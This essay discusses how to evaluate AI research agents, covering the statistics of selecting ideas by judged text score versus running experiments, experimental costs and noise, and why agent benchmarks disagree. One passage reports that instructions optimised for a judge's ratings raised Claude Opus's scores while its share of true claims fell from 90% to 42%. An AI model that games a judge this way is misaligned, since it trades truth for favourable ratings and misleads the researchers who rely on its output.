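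In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about whether AI will soon improve itself. The study's paper states more directly that some of the core team think runaway progress of this kind is unlikely to be imminent. They say this view could have affected both the study's design and its interpretation. To limit the effect, they recruited collaborators with other views and released reviews and much of the underlying material. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions. For future studies, Kapoor and Narayanan want the core team to include people who disagree with them.

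The task's design may also have contributed to the failures. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report finding nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the negative-results paper on TabPFN. They had six days, while the original researchers had spent months on their projects, and nobody tested a human researcher under the same limit. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would probably have produced longer papers with the same faults, because the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and the agents had not used the resources they already had.

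## What is lost when ideas are never run, and what running them misses

Suppose a research group has 200 ideas and can run only ten of them. It could have a judge score all 200 and accept the top one, or run ten chosen at random and keep the best. The better choice depends on how closely the judge's scores track the ideas' quality.

### Choosing from 200 ideas

Suppose the true quality of ideas and their text scores each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two have correlation *r*. The highest of 200 independent scores is 2.75 on average. An idea with a text score of *t* has an expected quality of *rt*, so the expected quality of the top-scored idea is 2.75*r*.

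If running an idea reveals its true quality, the group that runs ten random ideas and keeps the best gets 1.54 on average, the expected highest of ten independent values. Trusting the text score is better only if 2.75*r* is more than 1.54, which requires *r* to be above 0.56.

That is a demanding standard. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, the correlations between scores before and after execution ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. Noisy reviews of the finished projects would have weakened these correlations. If the noise were as large as the real differences in quality, a true *r* of 0.56 would appear as about 0.40. The 95% interval for the overall scores of AI ideas runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, which excludes even 0.40. The interval for effectiveness reaches 0.54, so it does not exclude 0.40.

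Generating more ideas does little to make up for an inaccurate judge. With *r* = 0.3, the group would have to score nearly 5,000 ideas to do as well as with 200 ideas at *r* = 0.4. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applies decision theory to a similar problem in drug discovery, where the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 despite large technological gains.

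Experiments are noisy too. Suppose each result equals the idea's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation *s*. If ten random ideas are run, the one with the best result has an expected quality of 1.54/√(1 + *s*²). If *s* = 1, this is 1.09, and choosing by text score is better when *r* is above 0.40.

The group can also combine the two methods by running the ten ideas with the highest text scores. Those scores average 2.04, so the ideas' expected quality is 2.04*r* before anyone runs them. The experiments then help find the best of the ten. The table gives approximate results.

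| Correlation *r* | Top text score, nothing run | Top ten run, exact results | Top ten run, noisy results (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The shortlist is better than ten random ideas if *r* is positive, no better if *r* is 0, and worse if *r* is negative. At *r* = 0.8, choosing by the noisy results alone is no better than choosing by the text score, so the group should weigh both.

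The cost of an experiment determines how long the shortlist should be. The next table assumes *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 1, and subtracts a cost for each run, measured in the same units as quality.

| Ideas run, by text score | Expected quality | After a cost of 0.02 per run | After a cost of 0.10 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
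| 10 | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.77 | 1.37 | −0.23 |
| All 200 | 1.94 | −2.06 | −18.06 |

At a cost of 0.02, the best shortlist has about ten ideas, and at 0.10 it has three. Above about 0.16, the group should run nothing and rely on the text score. If runs were free, it should run everything, because any filter may discard the best idea. In a related result, *Dynamic screening* (2022) proves that when only a very small share of candidates can be kept, one round of screening selects better candidates than two distinct rounds with the same kind of noise. When a large share can be kept, two rounds can do better.

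The calculation assumes that the 200 ideas are independent, which is optimistic because models repeat themselves, and 200 generated ideas may contain far fewer distinct ones. It also assumes that *r* is the same for every kind of idea.

### Text scores as a cheap filter

Even a weak filter can be worth using. With noisy experiments and *r* = 0.3, running the filter's top ten ideas instead of ten random ones raises the expected quality of the winner from 1.1 to 1.6. Si and colleagues paid $25 per review in 2024, so one expert review of each of the 200 ideas would cost $5,000. Having people carry out just two ideas would cost more, and a model could review all 200 for much less.

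*DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery, gives a similar result. A simulated program with a budget of 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time without a scoring model, and 73% of the time when a model scored 20 molecules for every one made and tested. Scoring 200 research ideas and running ten would match that 20-to-1 ratio. However, the simulation sets the scoring model's accuracy, while the accuracy of a language-model judge on research ideas is uncertain.

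Reading can also check novelty, which running an idea can't, and remove plans with glaring faults before anyone spends money on them.

A group that filters ideas can't tell how good its filter is unless it also runs some of the ideas the filter rejected, because the shortlisted ideas all have similar text scores. A filter with a true correlation of 0.56 would show a correlation of only about 0.24 within its top ten of 200 ideas, even if the experiments had no measurement error. Someone who looked only at those ten might wrongly conclude that the filter was useless.

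### What is lost when nobody runs the ideas

Without execution, nobody can correct the ranking of ideas. Some ideas' scores fall much further than others after execution, which can change the order. If every score fell by the same amount, the initial optimism would do little harm because the order would stay the same. In the study by Si and colleagues, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before execution and slightly lower afterwards.

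Unexecuted plans can also contain unnoticed obstacles. One of the AI proposals in that study, Entropy-Guided Prompt Mutation, included a baseline called Monte Carlo dropout, which requires access to a network's internals. The executor had to drop the baseline because the plan used models that don't give outsiders such access. Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting called for two datasets that lacked the social information the experiment needed. Another idea was so vague that its executor had to invent part of the method, and Si and colleagues ended that project. A careful reader could have found these problems, but they become hard to miss when someone needs the data or has to write the code.

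Automated projects also run into obstacles. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with a chain of six agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. A benchmark that assessed only the proposals would not have revealed the three failures.

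Recorded failures are useful. If ten ideas of the same kind all fail, the success rate for that kind is probably below 26%, because at that rate ten straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time. If nobody runs the ideas, there is no such evidence, and another group may propose the same thing next year. Outcome forecasters also need records of failures, since published papers report so few of them.

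Yang and Shi tested whether seeing results improves a model's ideas by giving GPT-6 Astra the outcomes of 100 small experiments, either correctly labelled or shuffled. On both benchmarks, its hypotheses scored about 1.4 points higher on *R*, their measure of surprising truth, when the labels were correct, so the model was using the content of the results. This doesn't show that the experiments were worth running, because on HPOBench simply asking for 40 hypotheses in one call did about as well and used fewer tokens.

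Finally, optimising a generator for a judge's ratings can raise its scores while making fewer of its claims true. In an early set of 72 runs by Yang and Shi, the judge's quality rating had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the number of true hypotheses, so it looked like a reasonable guide. But when Claude Opus was given instructions they had optimised for the judge's ratings, its average score on HPOBench rose from 8.17 to 9.96 out of 20, while the share of true claims fell from 90% to 42%.

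A correlation measured on ordinary ideas may therefore not hold for ideas that an optimiser has chosen for their high scores. A second judge from another company also rated the optimised claims as more novel, but it rated their quality lower in all six comparisons. Scoring novelty and quality separately, with more than one judge, would have given some warning.

### What running an idea can miss

Automatic execution favours ideas whose effects can be measured quickly. Scoring a solution in TasteVal typically takes less than ten minutes, and each task needs only one GPU. Many useful ideas don't fit this format. A better way to explain a model's behaviour may have no agreed score, and the value of a new dataset may become clear only when other researchers use it. Si and colleagues rewarded only effectiveness in their automated study, and suggest adding measures of novelty and interestingness.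 Those measures would bring back some of the difficulties of judging text.

These tests also largely miss theory and the choice of problem. A higher benchmark score can't settle a mathematical claim the way a proof can. An execution benchmark usually supplies the problem, so it can't show whether the problem was worth solving. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents can't choose a set of hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, just by improving a fixed score.

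Small experiments can mislead researchers about which ideas work at a large scale. A change that helps a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, and a change that looks useless in the small model may help the large one. The second mistake is harder to discover, because few people will pay to scale up an idea that has already failed. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* still uses a small image classifier, because having agents train a next-generation model would be prohibitively expensive.

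A good idea can also fail because of bad code, and Si and colleagues found that changing the executor can halve the completion rate. In the selection example, if the code for five of the ten random ideas crashes regardless of the ideas' quality, the expected quality of the best remaining idea falls from 1.54 to 1.16. Faulty code that runs is worse, because it gives a low score to a method that hasn't really been tested. Trehan and Chopra list drifting from the plan during implementation as one of their agents' recurring failures.

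Small improvements are hard to distinguish from noise. The public leaderboard for the optimizer contest that Prime Intellect used lists the baseline at 3,250 training steps, but the same baseline needs 3,290 steps to pass Prime Intellect's own check. Comparing a result measured under one rule with a baseline measured under the other could falsely suggest or hide an improvement of about 1%.

Repeating the runs helps, but a small improvement can take many runs to detect. Suppose the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, and a new method raises the average score by half a point. Researchers would need about 63 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. An execution benchmark that runs each idea once will miss many such improvements, although several of them together could matter a great deal.

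The right number of repeats depends on the size of the improvement, which researchers don't know in advance. The expected loss from choosing the wrong method is the gap between the methods multiplied by the chance of a mistake. This loss is small when the gap is tiny, because a mistake hardly matters, and when the gap is large, because a mistake is unlikely. When researchers compare a new method with a known baseline, the loss is greatest at a gap of about 0.75 standard errors. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) shows that when each observation has a cost, no single sample size is generally best for every gap. The paper instead uses the size that minimizes the worst-case expected total cost.

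### Why agents can beat experts and still fail at research

Recent results on research agents seem to conflict. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts. But on InnovationEval, agents without prior knowledge of a published method achieved at most 15% of its gain, and in the main shadow evaluations, the original researchers rejected both papers. The three studies differ in several ways at once.

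| | TasteVal | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Improve a given score | Invent a method that improves given scores | Answer a research question |
| Agents discussed here | Opus 5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, with a repeat by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Standard | The best expert attempt under the same limits | The gain from one successful paper | Acceptance at a leading conference |
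| Budget | 40 GPU hours | 3,000 GPU hours | Six days, $3,000 in model credit and GPU time |

The studies conflict partly because they tested different models. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are consistent, as it took part in all three studies and fell short in each, with a compute multiplier of 0.59 on TasteVal. Opus 5.5, which produced the strongest TasteVal result, was not tested in the other two. Newer models also keep making progress for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn found that 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Agents that persist longer might do better in the shadow evaluations, where earlier agents gave up on their most ambitious goals within ten hours.

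But the model version can't explain everything. Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it may have been about as efficient as the best experts. The same model wrote the two papers that the original researchers rejected. This contrast must come mainly from the tasks, the scoring or the software around the model.

The tasks call for different abilities. On TasteVal, an agent can try a filter, see the score and adjust the filter. In the shadow evaluations, it first has to decide what a convincing result would look like. Multipliers were lower on TasteVal tasks without a visible score, which fits this explanation, although the drops were not statistically significant. InnovationEval supplies scores, but its strong baseline leaves less room for known techniques, and Owen and Bye conclude that both invention and execution are bottlenecks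 there.

The scoring makes the contrast look larger, because the 2.3 figure is for computing time, and Opus 5.5's lead in final scores was only about 14%. TasteVal also compares agents with people who had the same 40 GPU hours, while the other two studies compare them with the results of successful or months-long human projects. An agent could match what an expert does in 40 GPU hours, and the work of both could still fall far short of a good paper.

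The results are therefore compatible. Current agents can be very efficient at improving a score they are given, but there is much less evidence that they can find new methods or design a convincing study. A better comparison would give the same agents and human experts the same problems under the same limits, with the score available in some runs and hidden in others. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which matter because results go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

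### The minimum a benchmark should report

A benchmark that scores only text can still provide evidence about whether ideas work, provided its developers run a sample of them. Readers need at least the following information to interpret the scores:

- **Selection:** how many ideas the system generated, how many the developers scored and ran, and how they chose them. The sample should include some ideas picked at random.
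- **Agreement with results:** the correlation between text scores and executed scores, with its uncertainty. If the system was optimised for the judge, the developers should measure this again afterwards.
- **Failures:** the completion rate, the reasons why runs failed, and the typical result as well as the best of N.
- **Implementation:** who or what ran the ideas, and how often a check found that the code matched the proposal. Running some ideas with a second executor would show how much the results depend on the first.
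- **Baseline and noise:** the strength of the baseline, the tuning and computing time it received, and the variation between repeated runs.
- **Conditions:** the model version, its training cutoff, the scaffold, the budget and the feedback the model received. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that changing the tasks, budget, coding agent or human comparison could change both their multipliers and the trend.

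Judges also need repeat tests. When Yang and Shi had the same judge rescore the same sets of hypotheses, the correlation between its old and new scores for individual sets ranged from −0.22 to 0.62. The average scores were much more stable, so such a judge may be adequate for comparing systems but not for picking one idea.

If the true correlation is around 0.3, estimating it to within about 0.2 would take roughly 80 executed ideas. Having people carry them out at about $2,900 each would cost about $232,000. On the nanoGPT problem, 80 runs of 25 minutes on eight GPUs would take about 267 GPU hours. At the $2.50 per GPU hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the runs would cost less than $700, plus the cost of writing the code.
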